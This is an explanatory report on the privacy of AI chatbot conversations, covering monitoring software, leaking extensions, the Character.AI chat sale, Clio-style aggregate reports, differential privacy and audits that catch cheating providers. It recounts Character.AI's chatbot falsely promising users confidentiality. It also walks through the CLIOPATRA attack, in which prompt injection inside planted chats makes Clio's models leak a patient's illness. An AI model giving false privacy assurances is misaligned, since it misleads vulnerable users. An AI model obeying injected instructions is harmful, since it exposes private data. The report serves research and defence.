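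A chilling effect comes from users' belief that somebody has access to their conversations. Keeping the monitoring secret can therefore prevent it for a while, but the breach of trust is worse when users find out. A clear promise that nobody will read certain conversations is better, but only if it is kept.

### Where monitoring software sends workers' data

Employees who know that their boss is watching may not know who else gets the data. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley, investigated this by testing nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and Deputy.

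The researchers posed as an employer to sign up for each monitoring product, then logged in as a worker. To see what data the software sent out, they used HTTP Toolkit, a program that intercepts internet traffic, on both the desktop and mobile versions, according to Northeastern Global News (2026). Schools use much the same technique when they decrypt pupils' traffic.

| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
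|---|---|
| Names, email addresses or other identifying data sent to outside companies | All nine products, in 121 instances |
| Data on workers' online activity sent to outside companies | All nine products, to 145 internet domains |
| Precise location tracking in the background or off the clock | Three products |
| Access to a phone's motion sensors needed to clock in | Three products |

The 121 instances involved Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, an advertising technology firm. The 145 domains included one belonging to Yandex, the Russian search company. Bussewitz reports that the vendors did not clearly disclose the practice.

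Time Doctor disputed what this meant. In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Bossware employer surveillance*, it said that the outside companies were documented suppliers or standard marketing tools, and that it shared nothing collected through its monitoring features. This statement and the researchers' counts could both be accurate, because a login page can send a worker's name and email address to an advertising company even if her screenshots are not shared.

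One company can own several domains, so the 145 domains may belong to far fewer companies. The counts also don't measure how many workers were affected. The true amount of sharing could be larger, though, because the researchers could see only data leaving the worker's or employer's device and would have missed anything a vendor later passed on from its own servers.

The investigators documented that identifying data reached outside companies, but job loss or other harm from that sharing is still a fear. Their paper, *Worker's Data Should Not be a Business Asset*, warns of such risks and asks for automatic deletion and a right to decline monitoring without losing pay. A right to decline would address both access and sharing. Automatic deletion limits what a vendor can later lose or sell, but it can't recall data that Facebook has already received.

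An employer that wants transcripts to check a chatbot's answers should ask where the monitoring software sends data before installing it, because the software could pass employees' data to several technology companies besides the one that runs the chatbot.

### Extensions and apps that leaked

Browser extensions have collected AI conversations on a large scale. In December 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The copying began with an automatic update in July. The extension and related ones containing the same code had more than eight million users in total.

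The extension inserted code into the chatbot's page, much as a school's monitoring software might, and copied the prompts, the replies and the time of each. It did this even when the VPN, the reason people had installed it, was turned off. The publisher shared the data with BIScience, an affiliated data broker. The extension's privacy policy mentioned the collection of AI conversations, but people who had installed an earlier version had little reason to read it again. The extension also had a feature that warned users when they were about to give a chatbot personal information.

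Later that month, another security company, OX Security, described two Chrome extensions with about 900,000 users between them. The extensions posed as an AI sidebar and asked people to agree to the collection of anonymous analytics, but instead sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes.

These totals are numbers of installations, and some of the people who installed the software may never have used a chatbot. Neither company identified anyone who was harmed. But the collection of both sides of private conversations is well documented, and users couldn't have prevented it by choosing a more careful AI provider.

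Apps that parents install to protect children have also leaked, sometimes because nobody had secured the server.

| When it came to light | Software | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | TeenSafe, for monitoring a child's phone | At least 10,200 records, including children's Apple account addresses and readable passwords |
| November 2023 | KidSecurity, for tracking children | More than 300 million activity records, with about 21,000 phone numbers and 31,000 email addresses |
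| March 2025 | Gaggle, in the schools of Vancouver, Washington | Almost 3,500 sensitive student documents |

ZDNet reported the TeenSafe leak, and Cybernews reported the KidSecurity leak. One phone can produce thousands of log entries, so it is hard to estimate from KidSecurity's 300 million records how many families the leak affected.

In the Gaggle case, reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press sent the Vancouver district a public records request about its monitoring. The reply included links to screenshots of what pupils had written, some of it about suicide, abuse or sexuality. The links needed no password. Gaggle then changed its system to require a login after 72 hours. It left the links open for the first 72 hours because school staff often receive alerts on their phones at night and have to act quickly.

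Helping a pupil quickly is a reasonable purpose, but it makes storage hard to secure. A counsellor who can't remember a password at midnight may reach the pupil too late. If the link needs no password, however, anyone who gets hold of the email can read the pupil's writing. Gaggle could send a short warning with the pupil's name and keep the writing behind a login, although the counsellor would then know less when deciding what to do.

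The extensions and the children's apps need different remedies. Browser makers can limit access by removing an extension or restricting which pages it may read. Rules on data brokers also matter, because copies of the conversations are sold. With TeenSafe and KidSecurity, better security would have helped, but collecting less data would have helped more reliably. A monitoring company can alert a parent about self-harm without storing a year of the child's messages.

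### The sale of Character.AI

A court may approve the transfer of Character.AI users' conversations. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

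By then, many users had reason to think that their conversations were confidential, because the chatbot had told them so. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them "Your privacy is my top priority" and promised that whatever they shared would stay between them. The US Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcies quoted a similar reply, in which the chatbot called itself a safe and confidential space. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" because it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories.

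The false promises are also faults in the model's behaviour. Testers found them in tests with invented users, before any real user's chats were up for sale. But a real user who believed the promises may have written things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, asked for protections in any sale. They pointed out that Character.AI's limits on under-18s were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

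The judge ordered an independent check. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thompson, to advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy. An ombudsman can recommend conditions, but the judge decides whether to impose them.

The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November. Character.AI selected it the next day, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, and later asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again.

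Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. The sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their main objections:

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.
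- It could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling users or the court.
- Under federal law, a company needs a parent's verified consent before it passes on the personal details of a child under 13.
- Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address and, for flagged users, the risk scores Character.AI had given them. These scores were presumably meant to keep people safe, but a buyer could use them to see which users the company considered at risk, or perhaps dangerous. Safety monitoring had created new sensitive information about people who were probably already among the most vulnerable on the service.

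Character.AI announced the result of the auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won again, at a much higher price, and the company now promised to leave out minors' data.

| | Deal before the auction | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million, in cash and other consideration |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer |
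| Under-18s' accounts and data | Included | Left out |
| Limits on later use | None in the contract | None given in the announcement |

The winning bid for Character.AI's app and ongoing business included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, owns the buyer, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million.

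In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the data will move so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, since someone who has written a story with the same character for two years may be more upset to lose it than to see the service change hands. But the company could move chats only if users agree, and people who want to keep their histories would have a good reason to respond.

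Leaving out under-18s improves on the first deal, but it may protect fewer children than it seems to. The company has to know who is under 18, and its records may show a 14-year-old as an adult if she registered as one. A user who wrote her messages at 16 may also be 18 now. The attorneys general had asked for protection for chats that people wrote as minors, even if those people are adults now. The announcement doesn't say whether the company will delete the records it leaves out.

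The buyer also gets the company's models, and Jones argues that the court should first find out whether the company had the right to collect and use the data that trained them. If the company trained its models on children's conversations, deleting the conversations would not remove what the models had learned from them.

As of 6 December, the court was scheduled to hear the proposed sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves, the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month. A recent case suggests that a judge can obtain privacy commitments from a buyer. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court approved its sale to a nonprofit led by its co-founder after the nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

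It is documented that a company told people their conversations were confidential and then offered those conversations for sale. The transfer of the chats is still only planned, and misuse by the buyer is feared but has not been documented. The immediate danger is that the buyer will share the chats with others, which a court can make less likely by imposing conditions on the buyer. But the conversations were available to sell only because Character.AI had kept them. Deleting old chats by default, unless the user chose to save them, would have left far fewer chats to sell.

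### When the reader is the danger

Some harms depend almost entirely on who is reading. In the tests of ChatGPT's alerts, a fictional 14-year-old named Amara lives with an abusive father, and even an accurate alert about her would presumably go to him.

Researchers have documented this pattern best among adults. For *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018), Freed and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors of abuse by a partner and 50 professionals who worked with such cases. They found that abusers seldom needed technical skill. The abusers often owned the phone, paid for the family's plan or knew the password, so the software treated them as authorized users. A linked parent's account gives an abusive father the same kind of authority.

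No published case seems to show a parent using a chatbot's alert in this way. The closest cases are the school alerts that may have outed pupils in Vancouver and Durham, which show that an alert can be dangerous even when the parent isn't violent. Storing messages for less time would do little, since a parent needs to see a message only once. The remedy has to limit access case by case. For example, a reviewer could have the option of sending an alert somewhere other than home when the conversation mentions abuse.

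Managers might use a record for something other than its original purpose. A company might keep Claude's transcripts to check its code, then search them for mentions of a union after a dispute. For AI conversations this remains a fear, but it has close precedents. Bărbulescu lost his job over private messages on an account he had opened for work. Separating the people who check the model from those who manage staff would reduce the risk, as would removing names before anyone reads the transcripts.

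Litigants can obtain AI conversations without installing any monitoring software. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuits. The order, which lasted until late September, covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, but not those of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

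Those users had done nothing to involve themselves in the dispute. Removing names and addresses protects most of them, but someone who described an unusual illness and a small town may still be recognisable. The courts restricted who could see the logs, so the conversations did not become public. But text that users deleted in June 2025 remained stored, though they reasonably expected it to disappear.

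Prosecutors can also use records of AI conversations. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that lawyer-client privilege did not protect documents a defendant had made with Claude while preparing his defence, because he had effectively discussed his case with a third party.

Deleting conversations early protects them most reliably from litigants, because a court can't order a company to hand over what it no longer has. But it also destroys evidence that users may need. Adam Raine's parents could describe months of his conversations with ChatGPT in their lawsuit because a copy had survived. If OpenAI had automatically erased everything after 30 days and he had kept no copy, most of the record of how ChatGPT answered him would have been lost.

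## Experiments in reporting on conversations without revealing them

A provider can share evidence of how its model behaves without handing over conversations. It can publish an aggregate report, which summarizes many conversations and is meant to reveal nothing about any one of them. In 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR used such reports to study Claude and its users without reading any conversations. But such reports can leak private details, and outsiders have to trust the provider to produce them honestly.

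### How Clio summarises chats

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which works much like the smart reports that Anthropic offers employers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. Claude reads each chat in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
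2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
4. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
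6. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

An analyst might learn that many people ask Claude to debug code or referee a fantasy game, but would not see what any of them wrote. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They also analysed 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. However, Claude both removes the private details and checks for them, so a detail it doesn't recognise as private can get through every step.

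The privacy protections also make Clio a poor tool for finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. Outsiders get only the version with these protections, but when Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they turn off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. Using Clio this way, they found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam.

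### What outside researchers learned

For the 2026 pilot, each of the three groups wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the Stanford group found that people had delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations in its sample. In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed.

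Outsiders can study a model's behaviour without reading anyone's chats, but they can't easily check whether their findings are true. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in each one, even when it behaved well. It may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The accuracy tests in the original Clio paper covered conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

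Poorly worded questions can produce misleading answers. Anthropic strongly suspected this had happened with one of Oxford's questions, so it withheld all the answers to it. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option, which would also make it easier to compare Claude's judgments with a person's.

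Anthropic limited its review of the work to privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, and it could not block a finding for being embarrassing. Apart from the withheld Oxford question, it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters and told the researchers why. Among clusters that described misuse, it redacted only those that explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards. There is good reason to keep such methods from the public, but an overseer would particularly want to see these clusters because they are evidence of where the safeguards fail.

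### An attack on Clio's summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to extract a person's illness from summaries like these. They attacked a copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's live system, using invented patients. Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms, and suspects she has asked Claude about her illness.

1. The attacker writes a chat that resembles hers, so that Clio will put the two in the same cluster.
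2. The chat also uses prompt injection: it tells the first of Clio's models to copy the text unchanged and the next to name the disease in its description.
3. If Clio publishes only clusters of at least 50 chats, the attacker sends 49 copies. The cluster then appears only if her chat has joined them.
4. When the report comes out, the attacker searches it for her age and symptom and reads off the disease.

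The researchers mixed each of 100 invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They ran the system with four families of AI models and assumed the attacker had a list of the 47 possible diseases. Guessing from the age, sex and symptom alone gave the right disease 22% of the time.

| Models running the system | Right disease, guessing when unsure | Cases where the attacker could be confident | Confident answers that were right |
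|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The confident answers are the most worrying, because the attacker knows which ones to believe. Clio's final privacy check did not prevent them. In a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the researchers ran the check on 163 descriptions that had given away a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy score. The checking model's reasoning was that age and sex are common information and that the descriptions contained no names.

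The attack gets much harder as the sample grows. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it confidently recovered 26 of 100 diseases from a sample of about 1,000 chats, 8 from 10,000 and 2 from 100,000. Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 chats per group, drawn at random from far more. If it drew one chat in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the woman's own chat would have only a 0.1% chance of being drawn.

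Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It doesn't publish the dates a sample covers until after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. It also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results, and the team identified nobody. But the team worked from finished clusters and did not plant chats, so its result is weak evidence that this attack would fail. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance.

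Anthropic's argument seems convincing for a one-off study. It would be weaker for regular oversight, where monitors might ask the same questions about faults every month so that people could compare the answers. An attacker would then know both the questions and the dates.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and is exploring better filters for private details. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will ever be enough, partly because an attacker can disguise the leak. In one variant of the attack, the published description looked like a request for help with a paper on covid-19 and a second disease, which was the one the patient had. They recommend a mathematical guarantee of privacy instead.

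### Planted markers and released interviews

Deep Mehta's *CanaryBench* (2026) measured a simpler kind of leak. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted markers, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. He then grouped the conversations by topic and looked for the markers in the published summaries.

When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained markers leaked at least one. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete text that looked like an email address, a phone number or a marker. This stopped all the leaks but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

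Neither result is surprising, because a summary that quotes people will repeat what they wrote, and software given a description of the markers will find them. Clio doesn't quote conversations, so its risk can't be estimated from the 50 leaks. Mehta applied both defences together, so the test can't show which was needed. He recommends both as a minimum, along with summaries that never quote and a human review before publication. For especially sensitive subjects, he suggests publishing only statistics. Deleting patterns would not have stopped the attack on Clio, because that attack used ordinary words for an illness.

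People can be recognisable even when a text contains no obvious identifiers. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about AI at work that its Interviewer tool had conducted with professionals, who had agreed to the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how someone could identify some of the scientists interviewed by giving a language model with web search only a few prompts in plain English.

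*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. In one version, the researchers had the model note what kind of public work someone in that profession would produce, pick out matching details from the interview, and search the web for the work, without ever asking it to identify anyone. Across the experiments, the searches led to a named person for 61 interviews, and a second attempt added 11. The researchers treated these 72 as candidates and checked them repeatedly, because the same interview could produce different names on different runs.

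People talking about their own research are easier to identify than someone asking for a recipe. Still, if an employer removes names from transcripts before grading a chatbot's answers, the transcripts may not be anonymous.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Unlike Clio's protections, it doesn't rely on a model to recognise what is private. Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a Clio-like system with this guarantee (*URANIA*, 2025).

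Take a collection of conversations *x*, and a second collection *x′* that is the same except that one conversation is missing. A reporting method *M*, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every possible set of results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The same must hold with *x* and *x′* swapped. This means that including one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance, δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy.

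Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular chat was in the collection. If δ is zero, the table shows the most the report could raise that estimate.

| ε | Largest change in probability | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million times | Almost 100% |

Urania groups conversations with a clustering method that adds random noise. It then samples conversations from each cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts, not the conversations, so it can't repeat a patient's story.

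Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared the topics it found with those found by a simplified version of Clio. Each value of ε here is the sum of the amounts they allowed for each step.

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting had an ε of 5, which is a weak worst-case privacy guarantee. When a language model compared individual summaries, it preferred Urania's to the other system's 62% to 70% of the time, so the summaries that remained were no worse. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

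The noise may protect people better in practice than its formal guarantee suggests. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε set to 25, which guarantees almost no privacy. With Claude models, the share of confident answers that were right fell from 100% to 48%. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also helped develop Urania, but the result is plausible because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in a summary.

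Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately. Someone who discusses the same illness in ten chats gets a much weaker guarantee, because in the worst case the effects of the ten chats add up. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

### Why strong privacy hides rare faults

A differentially private report has to look almost the same whether or not it includes any one conversation, so it can't reliably reveal something terrible that a model does in only one. If Allan Brooks's million-word exchange with ChatGPT counted as one conversation, a report with a small ε would look nearly the same without it.

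The formula also limits how few faulty conversations a report can reliably detect. Suppose a report should raise an alarm 95% of the time when *k* conversations contain a fault, and no more than 5% of the time when those conversations are absent. Each conversation can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e^ε, so *k* of them can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). Going from 5% to 95% takes a factor of 19, so *k* must be at least about 3/ε. The report needs at least three faulty conversations when ε is 1, and about 30 when ε is 0.1.

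No method could do better than that, even one designed to find a single known fault. A system that searches for unexpected topics does worse. At Urania's strictest setting, the noise typically shifts a keyword count by about 7 in either direction. A keyword that matched no conversations would appear to match three or more about 30% of the time, so nobody could distinguish three real cases from none. The noise would hardly matter if there were 3,000 real cases.

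Differential privacy therefore works well for measuring common faults, such as flattering users or leaving out a crisis hotline. A provider could publish the rate of such a fault across a million conversations with a strong privacy guarantee and almost no loss of accuracy. For rare and serious faults, someone has to read individual conversations, preferably with the permission of the people who had them.

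### Safety checks on encrypted data

Another approach is to examine individual cases while they stay encrypted. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, which checks an AI agent's actions before it takes them. For example, an office agent might be allowed to read internal prices but not to send them to a customer. An outside security firm could check each email before the agent sends it, but the firm would then see the prices.

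SealCall avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Software the user controls turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers, encrypts it and sends it to the firm. The firm's server calculates how closely the list resembles examples of unsafe actions and returns the encrypted scores. The user's software decrypts them and blocks the action if any score is above a threshold.

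Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,252 recorded actions, of which 535 were unsafe, and report a mean F1 of 0.840. F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 90% recall but 50% precision scores 0.64. SealCall's published averages imply that it caught about 446 of the 535 unsafe actions and wrongly blocked about 80 of the 717 safe ones, a precision of about 85%. But 43% of the actions in the test were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were, the same detector's precision would be about 7%.

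The encryption never changed a decision in 760 comparisons, and scoring an action took about 0.18 seconds. The detector did less well. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can also run on encrypted numbers, scored 0.913 on the same data. At a stricter setting, SealCall scored 0.812, while a simple classifier that knew only the names of the tools scored 0.846. SealCall also did badly when the researchers kept the action the same but changed what the user had authorised. They built 80 situations with four decisions each, and it never got all four right.

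SealCall is also limited as a form of oversight because the outside firm can't decrypt the scores, so it never learns how often the agent tried something unsafe. Only the user's side knows, and it would have to choose to report the results. The design also depends on the firm calculating the scores honestly, since a dishonest firm could return a false score.

### Catching a provider that cheats

A report can protect everyone's privacy and still mislead, because the provider may choose which conversations to analyse or behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches and deleted what it found. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam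 advertisements than the public did.

Godinot and colleagues designed an audit in which the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will examine:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random and retrieves the answers through private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the provider which ones the auditor looked up.
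4. The auditor calculates the result, and also compares a few answers with ones it already has from another source, such as the provider's public service. A mismatch suggests cheating.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 49% of women, and the rules allow a gap of at most 10 percentage points. In an ordinary audit of 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the lender can pass by falsifying 20 answers. If the auditor instead secretly picks the 4,000 people from a set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the lender has to falsify answers across the whole set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than in the full set.

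Godinot and colleagues prove that a cheating provider can pass with probability 1 − *r* if it falsifies this many answers:

(*d* − *t* + √(2 ln(4/*r*) / *n*)) × *N*

Here *d* is the true gap, *t* is the permitted gap, and *n* and *N* are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the full set. The lender would falsify about 760 answers to have a 95% chance of passing. If the auditor has 50 answers to compare and the lender fails to recognise 80% of them as checks, the chance of catching the lender rises from 18% in the ordinary audit to 79%.

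However, the proof shows only that this many false answers are enough to pass, and fewer might also be enough. A lender willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could falsify about 100 of the 20,000. That is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the comparison would again catch it only about 18% of the time.

In calculations based on real data about credit, criminal justice and hate speech, the new method roughly doubled the chance of detecting a cheat. With 50 comparison answers, the chance rose from 68% to 90% in the best case and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst. Most of the doubling comes from a difference in how much of its gap the simulated provider hid. It hid half in the ordinary audit, while the reported numbers for the new method match hiding almost exactly the whole gap.

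### Whether this works for chatbots

Godinot and colleagues tested models that give yes-or-no answers, not chatbots, but they argue that the method extends to other measures as long as the auditor can calculate how much one changed answer affects the result. A chatbot audit could meet that condition. For example, a provider might answer 10,000 prepared messages from imaginary teenagers, and the auditor could secretly retrieve 1,000 of the replies and record whether each mentioned a crisis hotline.

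Several problems would remain. A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so a reply that doesn't match an earlier one is weak evidence of cheating. The auditor would have to compare rates over many replies. Long conversations are harder to audit because each user message depends on the last reply, and the agreed set can't include every possible continuation. The provider could also use a more careful model for all 10,000 messages. Only the comparison with its public service would reveal that, and ordinary test accounts like those of Common Sense Media already allow such a comparison without cryptography.

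Because the method checks new answers to prepared questions, it also can't confirm a provider's report about past conversations with real users. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), by Google researchers, addresses part of that problem with a system that combines differential privacy with trusted execution environments, the sealed processors that some private chatbots use. Outsiders can check whether the system has violated its privacy guarantees, even if the provider doesn't cooperate.

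A proof that the provider protected people's privacy doesn't show that it analysed a fair sample or asked a useful question. An auditor could test the sample by using many ordinary accounts to hold conversations that reliably trigger a known fault, then checking whether the fault appears in the next report. Annamalai and colleagues used much the same method to extract a patient's illness, so a provider that gets better at filtering out planted chats would also be harder to audit.

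## Proposals for what providers should disclose, and to whom

Privacy techniques can limit what a disclosure reveals, but someone still has to decide who should receive it. A bill in the US Senate would let parents read everything their child and a chatbot write to each other, while California will soon require a yearly count of crisis referrals that includes no text from the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. The schemes that reveal the most about one person are generally the least useful for correcting the model.

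### Users

Users have already seen their own conversations, so giving them a copy exposes nothing new. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their chats, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), the bill that would let parents see their children's chats, would also give some families a right to export data. If a provider closed a minor's account for lack of parental consent, the child or parent would have 90 days to request a copy of the data. The rule covers data that the provider collected from the user or that the user submitted. A provider could read this as excluding the chatbot's replies, which someone checking the model would need.

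An export helps oversight only if the user gives it to somebody. Moore and colleagues used logs that people had donated, so nobody had to read a conversation against its owner's wishes. Donors can still expose other people, such as a friend whose troubles they described to the chatbot. Donated logs would be easier to trace to a particular update if every exported reply carried its date and the exact model version.

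A fault report exposes much less, because the user flags one bad reply and sends only the messages needed to understand it. Such reports helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code, but Allan Brooks sent OpenAI similar evidence and got mostly generic answers. The CHATBOT Act would require an easy way for minors and parents to contact the provider about any matter related to a minor's use. As introduced, it sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the provider to investigate.

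SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state. This narrow category would not include bad advice about food or medicine.

### Parents and the CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), to give the bill its full name, on 28 April with one more senator from each party. The bill as introduced treats two age groups differently:

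- **Children under 13** could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls.
- **Teenagers from 13 to 17** would need a parent's verified consent. The provider would have to offer the parent a family account, but the parent could decline it. The teenager's account would then stay locked at the most protective settings.

In a family account, the parent could read "a full record of the conversations and activity" and use tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what it contains. The parent would also be alerted if the child tried to get around a control. The parent could set how long the chatbot remembers what the child has told it, but this would not delete anything from the parent's record.

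The bill covers services that mainly provide a chatbot, and excludes products limited to teaching or customer service. It would therefore probably not cover a homework tutor, although a tutor can also give a child harmful advice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection, and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026 without recorded objection, according to *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026). Cruz told the committee that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal ideation, refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where there is a family account, notify the parents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). These duties were not in the original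 family-account provisions.

The bill then went to the full Senate, which does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

On the same day, the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would by default let providers keep minors' personal information for only 30 days, unless parents extended the limit. Senator Ed Markey, the bill's sponsor, defended the limit as a guardrail against a permanent memory for minors. The two bills could conflict if a transcript that a provider keeps for a parent counts as information it should have deleted.

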